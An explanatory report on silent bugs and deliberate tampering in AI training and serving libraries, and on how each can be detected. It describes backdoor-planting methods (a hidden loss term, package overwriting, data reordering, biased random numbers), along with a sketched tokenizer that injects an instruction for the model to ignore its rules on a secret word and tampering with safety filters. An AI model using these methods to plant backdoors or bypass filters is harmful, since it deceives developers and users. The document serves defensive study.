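# Silent faults and tampering in AI training libraries, and how they are detected

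## What training libraries do and what a silent fault is

A training library is software that carries out the computations by which an AI model learns from data. PyTorch and TensorFlow are general-purpose examples. Megatron-LM, from the chip maker NVIDIA, and DeepSpeed, from Microsoft, work on top of PyTorch and spread the computation over many GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Few model developers write this software themselves. They install it as packages, and each package has dependencies (other packages it needs to run), which have their own, called transitive dependencies. Developers also combine libraries. The BLOOM project, which trained a language model with 176 billion parameters, took its model code and data loading from Megatron-LM and its optimizer from DeepSpeed, then ran the combination on 384 GPUs for three and a half months, according to *Towards Understanding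 Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025).

A mistake anywhere in that stack can change what the model learns. Many mistakes stop the program, which prompts an engineer to look for the cause. Others are harder to deal with because the program runs to the end, prints plausible numbers and saves a model that differs from the one its developers specified.

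### One training step, layer by layer

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Training adjusts the weights by repeating a short cycle many thousands of times.

The cycle starts with the data loader, which reads text, splits it into tokens (words or parts of words) and groups the texts into a batch. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to large training runs from the AI company Hugging Face, gives 4 to 60 million tokens as the usual batch size for recent language models. Texts differ in length, so the loader fills out the shorter ones with padding tokens, which later steps must ignore. Faults can occur even at this stage. Yu and colleagues record a bug in Colossal-AI, another library for distributed training, that made the loader supply the same prompts repeatedly while the program kept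 running normally.

In the forward pass, the model code runs the batch through the model's layers and produces a probability for every possible next token at every position. This code often comes from a library of ready-made models such as Hugging Face's Transformers. A loss function then compares the probabilities with the tokens that came next and returns a single number, the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. In the backward pass, PyTorch works back through the recorded operations and computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how the loss would change if that weight rose a little. The optimizer uses the gradients to adjust every weight slightly.

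Training on several GPUs requires synchronisation. In data parallelism, the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients before the optimizer updates the weights, which keeps all copies the same. Larger models do not fit on one GPU. Hugging Face estimates that the weights, gradients and optimizer data of a 7-billion-parameter model take 112 GB, while an NVIDIA H100 has 80 GB of memory. Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed therefore also split the model itself across GPUs, which then have to exchange intermediate results during the forward and backward passes.

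The Python code that developers see does almost none of this arithmetic. A line that multiplies two matrices calls a kernel, a small program for one operation on one type of processor. Some kernels belong to PyTorch, some to the chip makers' mathematical libraries and some to specialised projects such as FlashAttention. Developers who want more speed can put a compiler between the Python code and the kernels. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the three stages of PyTorch's own compiler, torch.compile. First, TorchDynamo records the operations of the running Python program as a graph. TorchInductor then merges and rearranges those operations and writes new low-level code. Finally, another compiler (Triton for GPUs, GCC or Clang for ordinary processors) turns that code into machine instructions. No person has written the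 resulting kernels, and in most cases no one has read them. The lowest layer is the driver, the chip maker's software that loads the machine code onto the GPU, reserves memory and starts each kernel.

After training, serving software such as vLLM or SGLang loads the weights and runs the forward pass for users with its own kernels and settings. A fault in this software can spoil the model's outputs even if training went perfectly. *Ekka* (2026), an analysis of 70 reported issues in serving software, traces about a quarter of the silent errors to the code or configuration that defines the model and about another quarter to kernels.

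### Accident and tampering

A silent fault is wrong behaviour of software that causes no crash, exception or warning. Researchers usually write "silent bug" or "correctness bug" and mean accidents. "Silent fault" also covers tampering, which is a deliberate change to library code meant to alter a model or its outputs. Tampering may aim to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. For example, a coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound code unless the prompt mentions a certain company, in which case it leaves a security hole. An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data, or by changing the loss function without altering the data.

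This report treats silent faults and tampering together because both change the computation without logging an error, and the same check can catch either. A division in the wrong place has the same effect whether someone put it there by mistake or on purpose, so comparing the library's results with correct ones can reveal it in both cases.

Tampering can be harder to detect than an accidental fault because a tamperer can design the change to evade checks. An accidental fault acts whenever its conditions arise, in tests as well as in production, and it doesn't adapt to new tests. A tamperer can make the altered code act only after the ten-thousandth step, only on more than 64 GPUs, or only when no debugging tool is running. Because the test suites of open-source libraries are public, a tamperer can also run them beforehand and adjust the change until they pass. Detection rates for accidental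 bugs are therefore an optimistic guide to how often tampering would be detected.

### A fault in the denominator

In late 2024, several libraries corrected an accidental fault in gradient accumulation, a method for training with batches too large for memory. The program splits the batch into sub-batches, runs the forward and backward passes on each in turn, adds up the gradients and runs the optimizer once at the end. The result should be the same as with the undivided batch. The usual practice, as Hugging Face's playbook describes it, is to average over the sub-batches so that their number doesn't affect the result. This works if every sub-batch contains the same number of tokens.

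Suppose one sub-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and the other has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0.

- Averaging the two means: (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5
- Weighting by tokens, which is correct: (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1

The error carries over into the gradients. Each of the 100 tokens should have a weight of 1/100. Under plain averaging, a token in the small sub-batch has a weight of 1/2 × 1/10, which is five times the correct weight, and a token in the large one has a weight of 1/2 × 1/90, a little over half the correct weight. As a result, the model learns too much from short texts and too little from long ones.

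*Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024) describes how the fault was found. Daniel and Michael develop Unsloth, a library for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). A user, Benjamin Marie, had noticed that training with accumulation gave a higher loss than training without it. They reproduced this by holding the total batch at 16 texts and changing only how it was split. Adding up the gradients at higher precision had not helped, which counted against the popular theory that rounding was the cause. When they removed the division by token count from the loss, the curves for all splits coincided, so the fault lay in the denominator. After fine-tuning with accumulation, the weights differed from those of the undivided run by 0.0196 to 0.0286 (the square root of the summed squared differences). Daniel and Michael put the part due to rounding at 0.0068. Somebody had described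 the problem as early as 2021, but the faulty calculation stayed in common use for three years.

Daniel and Michael offer a proof that the faulty loss is always higher than the correct one. The proof assumes that the sub-batches have the same total loss, which may not be true of real text. If the two means in the example are swapped, averaging still gives 1.5, but the correct value rises to 1.9. A developer therefore could not have relied on a loss that was too high to find this fault.

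Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), published a day later, explained how the fault arose in Transformers. The library's models had a default loss function that returned the mean over whatever batch it received, and the Trainer, which runs the training cycle, relied on that default. Taking the mean is correct for a single batch, and averaging those means is correct when the sub-batches have equal numbers of non-padding tokens, so separate tests of the two steps would have passed. The fix sums the losses of all tokens and divides once by the number of non-padding tokens in the whole batch.

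The repair was incomplete, however. Another member of the team, muellerzr (2024), showed in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* that the same error arises between GPUs, because each one has the token count only for its own share of the data. An exact result requires the GPUs to exchange counts, which takes time, and muellerzr left users to decide whether removing the small remaining difference was worth the delay. According to Hugging Face's current documentation, *Gradient accumulation*, the Trainer also still divides by the number of accumulation steps if a user supplies a custom loss function that does not take the token count.

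### Rounding and nondeterminism

Rounding was a sensible first suspect, because it does make correct programs disagree. A 32-bit floating-point number, the standard format for such work, holds about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000 the numbers that the format can represent lie 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

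Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. A GPU adds thousands of terms in parallel, and the order can depend on the batch size, the number of GPUs, the version of a kernel or which part of the chip finishes first. Runs of the same program on the same data can therefore give slightly different results, which is called nondeterminism. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) does not guarantee bit-for-bit identical results across releases or platforms, or between CPU and GPU. Even a single matrix product may come out slightly differently when the library computes it as part of a larger group. Fixing the random seeds does not remove these differences, according to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), though users can switch some operations to deterministic algorithms. Much training now uses 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, for which the rounding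 is far coarser.

Two correct programs rarely agree exactly, so comparing them requires a tolerance, and the comparison will miss any fault or careful tampering that stays within it. A single fixed tolerance doesn't work for a whole model because, as Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *TTrace*, rounding errors build up from layer to layer and different parts of a model use different number formats.

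### How often silent faults occur, and of what kinds

In an early systematic study, *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues reviewed 1,168 closed bug reports on Keras, the part of TensorFlow that most of its users work with directly. They kept 77 reports of bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, that others could reproduce and that had not stopped the program. Wrong calculations were the largest group (29.9%), followed by wrongly applied settings (20.8%), misleading displays (19.5%) and errors in saving or reloading a model (13%).

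One user trained a toy model to 100% accuracy, but got 50% after saving and reloading it. Another set the learning rate, which scales the optimizer's steps, to zero, but the weights kept changing. In a third case, similar to the gradient-accumulation error, Keras gave batches of different sizes equal weight when averaging their losses. For a batch of two samples with mean loss 10 and a batch of one with loss 9, it reported 9.5 instead of about 9.67. The gradients were correct, and only the displayed loss was wrong. Of 103 developers whom Tambon and colleagues surveyed, 72.8% considered silent bugs a bigger problem than ordinary ones.

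The sample of 1,168 contains only faults that somebody noticed, reported and saw fixed, so 77 out of 1,168 is not the rate at which silent faults occur. It excludes the faults that nobody noticed, which matter most here. The proportion also depends heavily on the software. Li and colleagues found that wrong results from the compiler alone made up 19.2% of PyTorch's high-priority reports from April 2024 to April 2025, almost the same share as compiler crashes.

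In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) targeted silent faults. They extended the older categories to nine kinds and recorded whether each has a general test, a rule that can tell correct results from incorrect ones without knowledge of the particular function. In the table, "eager" is PyTorch's normal mode, which runs each operation as the program reaches it.

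| Kind of silent bug | What goes wrong | General test |
|---|---|---|
| Eager vs compiled | Behaviour changes under torch.compile | Partial |
| Eager vs just-in-time | Behaviour changes under PyTorch's separate torch.jit compiler | Partial |
| CPU vs GPU | Behaviour depends on the processor | Partial |
| Performance degradation | The program takes too much time or memory | No |
| Wrong save/reload | The model changes when saved and loaded | No |
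| Wrong displayed message | Output or error text misleads the user | No |
| Wrong gradient | The backward pass gives wrong values | Yes |
| Wrong outputs | A function returns wrong values | No |
| Functionality not working as expected | Everything else | No |

A general test for gradients is to shift an input slightly and measure how the output changes. The three partial entries rely on running the same program in two ways, which reveals only numerical differences.

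Zhang and colleagues used a tool that turns old bug reports into tests for similar functions, and found 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch, one of the most heavily used libraries in the field. Of these, 23 had been there for more than three years, and comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 30. Not all of them threaten a model. Seven are misleading messages, and two of the four wrong outputs come from functions that only report whether a feature is available.

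### The order of the checks

Most kinds of fault have no general test, so a team has to combine several checks. Most teams begin with the loss curve and benchmark scores, which they already have, and perhaps a scan of the finished model for backdoors. To check the software itself, the team can first confirm that the installed package is the one its developers published, then review the code, scan it automatically and rebuild it from source. Before a long run, it can compare the library's results with those of a reference implementation, a simpler or independent program that it trusts to be right. During the run, it can monitor invariants, conditions that must hold at every step of correct training. Afterwards, the team or an outsider can repeat part of the computation or ask for a mathematical proof that it took place as claimed. The compiler and the serving software need their own tests,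 and the serving software must be tested for as long as the model is in use.

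## How tampered library code changes a model

Researchers have published several ways that altered library code can change a model. The code can add a hidden task to the loss function, replace another package's functions, choose the order of the training data, or bias the program's random numbers. Each method leaves traces, but rarely where developers usually look.

### A hidden task in the loss function

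The gradients and the optimizer's updates depend on whatever value the loss function returns. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, planted backdoors by changing only the code that computes the loss. They did not change the developer's training data, optimizer, model architecture or settings such as the learning rate.

In a blind attack, the attacker writes the code before training begins, knowing the task, the general kind of data and the likely model designs. The attacker doesn't see the training data, can't watch the run and never gets the finished model.

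In each step where it acts, the code first computes the ordinary loss on the batch. It then copies the batch, inserts the trigger into the copies, gives them the labels that the attacker wants and computes a second loss on them. The loss function returns a weighted sum of the two:

L = α₀ · L_main + α₁ · L_hidden

Suppose the ordinary loss is 0.30, the hidden loss is 2.00 and their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The function returns the weighted sum, 0.47. The optimizer can lower this number by improving the model at either task, so over many steps the model learns both.

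The loss weights are hard to set because the right values depend on data and a model that the attacker never sees. If α₁ is too small, the model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its real task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore had the code compute the weights during training, using an existing method for training one model on several tasks. The method computes a gradient for each loss and picks the weights, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. In a test on handwritten numbers, fixed weights reduced accuracy on the real task from 95.8% to 94.5%, while computed weights gave 96.0%.

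Their main results are below. The photographs come from ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes.

| Ordinary task | Hidden behaviour | Ordinary accuracy, without and with backdoor | Hidden behaviour, without and with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs (trained from scratch) | Answer "hen" if the image contains a nine-pixel pattern | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
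| The same (fine-tuned) | Answer "hen" if a single pixel is altered | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| The same (fine-tuned) | Answer "hen" if a certain toy is in the scene | 69.1%, 68.7% | 0%, 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Multiply the two digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 1%, 95% |
| Counting the faces in a photograph | Identify four particular people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | Answer "positive" if the review names Ed Wood | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

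The film reviews are the most relevant case for language models. Ed Wood was a director known for terrible films, and reviewers mention him to insult other directors' films. The trigger therefore occurs in ordinary text, so the attacker doesn't need access to the model's inputs. The starting figure of 53% is high because a normal model also calls many reviews positive. The drop in ordinary accuracy is about five reviews in a test set of 5,000. Accuracy varied between 90.7% and 91.4% in other runs without an attack, so a drop that small would not have looked like tampering.

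The attack leaves traces in the computation. In the example above, a correct loss function run on the same batch with the same weights would return 0.30 instead of 0.47. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at three of the most popular PyTorch projects, including Transformers, and found that the existing tests would have missed this difference because they checked only the shape of the loss (how many numbers it contained and how they were arranged), not its value.

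In the basic attack, the second task adds one forward pass and two backward passes to the usual one of each, so an altered step requires more than twice the computation, plus extra memory. To notice this, a developer needs to know how long a clean step takes on the same hardware with the same batch size, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that many popular libraries have no such baselines. The attack also adds branches to the computational graph, PyTorch's record of the operations that led to the loss. These branches are a more specific sign of tampering, and a monitor can detect them by comparing the graph with a trusted copy during the run. The monitor has to check every step, because altering only some of them can be enough to plant a backdoor. Scans of the finished model are a weaker defence, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov could adapt the attack to defeat the ones they tried.

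### One package overwriting another

An attacker can change how a training library behaves without editing the library itself. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) shows that a dependency can do this because Python does not isolate packages from one another.

When a program imports a package, Python loads the package into the program's memory and runs its start-up code. Functions, classes and global variables are objects in that memory, and the program finds them by name. Any package can import another and attach one of that package's names to a different object. Python keeps only one copy of each package in a running program, so any code that later looks up the name there gets the replacement.

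Gao and colleagues give a harmless example. A small package sets PyTorch's constant for pi to 3.0 when it loads. Any program that imports this package will get 3.0 whenever it reads the constant, even if it imports PyTorch again afterwards. PyTorch's files on disk remain as its developers published them.

Once a program calls a function in a compromised dependency, that function can find and change local variables that the caller never passed to it. This works because Python lets a running function inspect the function that called it, the one that called that, and so on.

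Each package that a program loads can write to the memory of all the others, and a training library can depend on many packages. Gao and colleagues count 305 direct and transitive dependencies for Transformers, including those that only its developers need, compared with 14 for Requests, a widely used package for web connections.

They sketch what an attacker could do with this in a finished AI service:

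- **Inputs.** A replaced tokenizer, the function that splits text into tokens, could add an instruction to each prompt telling the model to ignore its rules if the user mentions a secret word. This would happen after any inspection of the user's text.
- **Outputs.** A replaced forward pass could return an answer of the attacker's choice when the input contains a trigger, and the normal answer otherwise. It could also hide the model's weights in the images that the model generates. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has room for 24 KB, so stealing a model of 7 billion parameters at two bytes each would take more than half a million images.
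- **Safety filters.** Many services send each prompt to a separate program that judges whether it is malicious. A compromised package could interfere with that request before it leaves the service, so that the filter judges the wrong text.

In these examples the weights do not change, so the strange behaviour would disappear if a developer moved them to a clean installation. This comparison is a useful test. Overwriting library code during training, however, could change the weights themselves. In Python, a dependency can replace a loss function as easily as a tokenizer, so the attack described by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov could come from a package that has nothing to do with loss functions. The model would keep its backdoor after the developer removed the package. Gao and colleagues do not test this combination.

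Conventional scanners for malicious packages look for unexpected network traffic and sensitive system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as starting another program. These are good signs of data theft, which requires reading files and sending them somewhere. Attaching a name to a different object requires no sensitive system calls or network traffic, because the program only changes its own memory, as every program does all the time.

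The tampering leaves a trace in the dependency's code, an assignment to something that another package owns. Gao and colleagues propose searching all direct and transitive dependencies for such assignments. They expect few legitimate hits, because packages rarely modify each other, and want engineers who understand machine learning to review each hit. If the code is disguised, finding the assignment also requires observing the package while it runs. A check inside the same program that compares the loaded functions with trusted copies is unreliable, because the compromised package could overwrite the check too. A separate program could inspect the memory instead, but Gao and colleagues consider this too complicated.

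Their evidence consists of short demonstrations, with no success rates. This matters little for the basic mechanism, because Python's rules determine what the code does, but the demonstrations don't show how easily an attacker could get such code into a popular dependency. To see how much attention developers pay to the risk, Gao and colleagues used language models to sort 549,635 issues and proposed code changes from 50 popular deep-learning projects. Only 1.4% of those in PyTorch and 0.9% of those in Keras touched on any safeguard against compromised dependencies. Even these figures are probably too high, because a manual check of a sample found that about a fifth of the items the models had flagged were irrelevant. Isolating pieces of code from one another, the safeguard that most directly addresses overwriting, came up at least ten times in only six of the 50 projects.

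### The order of the data

The data loader normally shuffles the training examples, so each batch is a random sample and the average of the batch gradients matches the gradient over the whole data set. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues investigated what an attacker could achieve by choosing the order of the examples without changing their contents in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021).

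Order matters because each batch changes the weights on which the next batch acts. Shumailov and colleagues write the weights after one pass through the data as follows, where θ stands for the starting weights, η for the learning rate, g for the gradient of a batch at the start and H for the rate at which that gradient changes as the weights change:

θ_new = θ − η · Σ g_j + η² · Σ H_j g_k (for every batch k that comes before batch j) + smaller terms

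Only the second sum depends on the order. For example, a model has a single weight θ that starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. Batch A has the loss θ²/2, so its gradient is θ. Batch B has the loss 2(θ − 1)², so its gradient is 4(θ − 1).

- A, then B: the weight goes from 0 to 0 to 0.40.
- B, then A: the weight goes from 0 to 0.40 to 0.36.

The difference of 0.04 is the second sum. Such differences largely cancel out over a long run when the order is random, but an attacker can make them add up.

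In the experiments, the attacker's code trains its own small model on the data passing through the loader. It collects the examples during the first epoch (one pass through the data). In later epochs, it ranks them by its own model's loss and delivers them in a chosen order, such as from easy to hard. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, this cut an image model's accuracy from 90.5% to between 26% and 31%, depending on the order. The model reached even that accuracy only in the first epoch, before the reordering began, and afterwards it did little better than guessing. Reordering whole batches without changing their contents did less harm. The image model's accuracy was 78% to 80%, and there was almost no effect on a small model that sorted news articles by topic.

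A more worrying experiment planted a backdoor, which is harder to notice than a model that fails to learn. The tampered code works out which gradient a batch of images with the trigger would produce, then searches the untouched training data for a batch with a similar gradient. The model learns to respond to a trigger that never appears in its training data. With a trigger that covered the picture like a flag, the backdoor worked 91% of the time when the attacker's code could read the model and up to 68% when it could not, compared with 99% when the trigger was openly added to the data. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed (78.5% instead of 79.6% in the 91% case). The attack's success varied widely, though. The 91% figure has a standard deviation of 13 points across target classes, and a trigger of nine white lines, which altered the pictures just as much, worked only 34% of the time,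 against about 11% in a normal model.

Shumailov and colleagues expect the attack to become more effective as data sets grow, because there are more natural examples to choose from, but their results suggest that larger batches weaken it. For the news model, with a trigger of 50 commas, the backdoor worked 69% of the time with batches of 32 examples, 36% with batches of 64 and 5% with batches of 128. Large language models train on batches of millions of tokens. The mathematical argument for the attack assumes that the gradients of the training examples vary in every possible direction, which is impossible for a model with more weights than examples. The attack still worked on the image model, which had more weights than examples, so the experiments are a better guide than the argument, but they covered only small models. The reordering attacks also use the first epoch for preparation, so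 they would have to work differently in a run that reads its data only once.

The trace left behind depends on the variant. Plain reordering uses every example once, so counting them doesn't detect it. But the loader shuffles the data using a random seed, so a developer who has recorded the seed can recompute the proper order on a clean machine and compare it with a log of the batches. The backdoor variant repeats some examples and leaves out others, which a count would show. In the experiments where the attacker's code couldn't read the target model, it also had to train a second model alongside the first, which takes processor time.

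### Biased random numbers

An attacker might also alter the generator that supplies most of a program's random numbers. A generator is a function that computes a long, random-looking sequence from a seed. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson altered the default generator in NumPy, the package most Python programs use for numerical work.

The attack targeted randomised smoothing, a test of finished models, rather than training. Randomised smoothing measures how much someone can alter an image before the model changes its answer. The test adds random noise to the image thousands of times and records the share p of cases in which the model gives its most common answer. For noise with standard deviation σ, it certifies that no change smaller than a radius R will alter the answer. Programs normally compute R as σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is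 the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, R is about 0.32. If altered noise raises p to 99%, R rises to about 0.58, although the model is no more robust than before.

The noise should follow a bell curve centred on zero. NumPy makes each noise value from 64 random bits, one of which sets its sign. Dahiya and colleagues biased that bit in one version of the attack and other bits in two more. When every value came out positive, the certified radius rose by at least half for 28% of the images, and in the worst case it was 81 times too large. The attack changed the model's accuracy too little to raise suspicion.

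The paper's abstract says that the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the American standards institute, fail to detect the attack, but its detailed results show that three of the 15 tests detected every version on sequences of a million bits. The subtlest versions went undetected on sequences of up to about 100,000 bits, far longer than the 100-bit minimum NIST recommends for those three tests. A developer can therefore detect the altered generator statistically, but needs a long sample to do so. Running the full set of tests takes hours, which rules out continuous checks during training.

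Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights, shuffle the data and, in many models, choose which parts of the network to switch off. Dahiya and colleagues argue that similar attacks on training are possible but do not demonstrate one. PyTorch has its own generator, which they did not alter. Planting a particular backdoor through a random number generator looks difficult. In the data-order experiments, the attacker's code chose examples by their losses or gradients, which a generator normally cannot access.

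### Known cases

The clearest public example of deliberate interference with training involves an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed the intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of a model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. In a statement quoted by Futurism, ByteDance said the target was a research project of its commercial technology team and denied any effect on its commercial projects, online business or large models. Social media posts had claimed that the incident affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars, which the company called exaggerated, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). The claim that the intern had used malware connected with Hugging Face appears only as an online rumour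 in Lv's fact check for Yicai (2024).

In November 2024 ByteDance sued the former intern in Beijing, alleging that he tampered with code in June and July of that year because he was unhappy with how the company had allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company wants 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. The Haidian District People's Court accepted the case, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. The suit concerns the infrastructure for training large language models, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). That seems to conflict with the company's earlier statement that its large models were not involved.

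The confirmed facts show that someone with legitimate access deliberately interfered with training. No backdoor has been confirmed, and the public accounts describe disruption, which is easier to notice than a backdoor. The tampering still allegedly went on for weeks. Checking that outside packages are genuine would not have prevented it, because the alleged changes were made inside the company.

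Reported attacks by outsiders have so far had aims other than changing a model. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that real attacks on machine-learning libraries had all followed the traditional pattern of compromising the user's operating system. Their main example is a PyTorch dependency that contained data-stealing code in December 2022. None of the incidents they list is a confirmed case of an outsider altering a model through a library. This is weak evidence that such tampering has never happened, because data theft produces network traffic that somebody can notice, while changing a variable in memory produces none.

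Patient tampering of this sort has a precedent in cryptography. Dahiya and colleagues recount how the US National Security Agency pushed to include a random number generator called Dual EC in an official standard. Researchers had raised doubts about its security by 2005, but the company RSA made it the default in its encryption library anyway. Documents leaked in 2013 revealed a secret programme to weaken encryption standards.

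### From small models to language models

Almost all the measured results above come from small models. The largest language model that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attacked was a version of RoBERTa with 82 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth the size of BLOOM. It only sorted reviews into positive and negative. The text model that Shumailov and colleagues used was smaller and simpler, and Dahiya and colleagues worked only with images.

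The 2025 examples by Gao and colleagues show that a dependency can change what a large language model receives and what the user gets back. This follows from how Python works and does not depend on the model's size. None of the four papers tests whether a hidden loss term or a chosen data order can plant a backdoor in a large language model during training. The loss attack seems more likely to work on a large language model than the data-order attack, because it amounts to training on two tasks at once, which larger models generally do well. It would also take more computation at that scale. Doubling the work of every step would be hard to miss on a run that occupies hundreds of GPUs for months, but altering a small share of the steps might go unnoticed.

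| Mechanism | Part of the training step touched | Trace left |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden task in the loss | Loss function, and through it the gradients and weights | Wrong loss for a given batch; extra passes, time and memory; changed computational graph |
| Overwriting by another package | Any function or variable that Python code can reach; after training, also inputs, outputs and safety filters | Code in a dependency that assigns to another package's names; no unusual system calls or network traffic |
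| Reordered data | Data loader | Batch order that does not match the recorded seed; possibly the cost of training a second model |
| Natural data chosen to imitate a trigger | Data loader | Repeated and missing examples |
| Biased random numbers | Shuffling, initial weights and other random choices (demonstrated only in a robustness test after training) | Skewed distribution, detectable in long samples |

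## What loss curves, benchmarks and backdoor scans can show

Loss curves, benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) and backdoor scans provide information about the training software's output, not the software itself. They can therefore reveal a fault only if it changes that output enough to stand out.

### Loss and gradient curves

Developers usually plot the loss and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradients) for every training step. A severe fault makes the loss jump or stop falling, but a milder one can leave both curves with a normal shape.

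Jiang and colleagues reproduced a fault of the milder kind in Megatron-LM. When the library split individual weight matrices across several GPUs, it computed a wrong mask and picked the wrong embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The error began in the first layer and spread to later ones. Even so, the loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3% from that of a correct single-GPU program.

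The gap was visible only because there was a second curve to compare, which a real run usually lacks. Nobody knows in advance what loss a new model should have after 4,000 steps, and a large model doesn't fit on one GPU for a reference run. An earlier model's curve is a poor substitute if the data, size or settings have changed.

Even with two curves to compare, developers have no agreed threshold for how large a deviation signals a fault. Jiang and colleagues report that developers typically pick a few percentage points ad hoc. A better threshold would be hard to set, because rounding makes correct runs drift apart too, by an amount that varies from model to model. The loss is also an average over all tokens, so the gap between curves is a poor measure of harm. Suppose the correct loss is 2.000. A fault that adds 1.0 to the loss of one token in a thousand raises the average to 2.001, while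 a fault that adds 1% to the loss of every token raises it to 2.020. The first fault may be more serious for the inputs it affects, yet its gap is 20 times smaller, and a 3% threshold would miss both.

Comparing the first few thousand steps is even less useful for detecting tampering, because altered code can activate later. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack code, for example, can stay inactive until the loss falls below a set value.

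Loss values are more useful when two runs should match almost exactly, as in the comparison that exposed the gradient-accumulation fault, because in ordinary training there is no second curve that the loss is expected to match.

### Benchmark scores

Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly. The questions are a sample of those that the benchmark's makers could have asked, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

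√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

If a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, its true accuracy could easily lie anywhere between 77.5% and 82.5%, so a fault that lowers accuracy by one percentage point doesn't show. Comparing two models on separate sets of 1,000 questions is less precise because both scores vary. The standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, so the scores must differ by about 3.5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation (at the usual 95% level). Detecting a one-point difference at that level would take about 12,000 questions per model.

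A paired comparison gets more out of the same questions. The team gives both models the same set and counts only the questions on which one is right and the other wrong. If b is the number that only the old model gets right, c the number that only the new model gets right and n the total, then:

- loss of accuracy = (b − c) / n
- standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, drop out of the error, so it matters much less whether the set happened to be easy or hard. How much this helps depends on how often the models disagree. Here are two ways to lose one point on 1,000 questions:

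- The models disagree on 12 questions, and the new model is wrong on 11 of them. The standard error is 0.35 points. Chance would produce so uneven a split about six times in 1,000.
- They disagree on 60 questions, and the new model is wrong on 35 of them. The standard error is 0.77 points. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four.

The first case is typical of two nearly identical models, such as the same weights run in two versions of the serving software. The second case is more likely after a complete retraining, because two correct runs with different random seeds also disagree on many questions. Either way, the team needs an older model or program that it trusts.

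Backdoors often leave benchmark scores close to normal. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoors into about 800 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each configuration, they also trained a clean model on the same material without the poisoned examples. The backdoored models' mean accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of the clean models'.

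Scores on TruthfulQA, one of the four benchmarks, moved by up to 10%. They fell in models whose backdoor switched off refusals and rose in models whose backdoor made answers negative. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar range of about −7.5 to +10 points. Hughes and colleagues conclude that routine monitoring of such scores can flag tampering. That seems optimistic for a team with a tampered library, because the shift is only visible next to a matched clean model, which the team doesn't have, and its direction depends on the attacker's goal.

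### Rare inputs and absent triggers

Some faults affect only a small share of inputs, such as texts of an unusual length. If a fault affects a share p of inputs, n independent random tests will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs affected | Chance that 10,000 tests miss the fault | Tests needed to find it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | less than 0.01% | about 3,000 |
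| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | about 3,000,000 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed is 3 divided by p. This assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use, and that the tester recognises every wrong output. Testers who recognise only half of the wrong outputs need twice as many tests. Security holes inserted by a coding assistant can be hard to recognise, because the code may still run normally.

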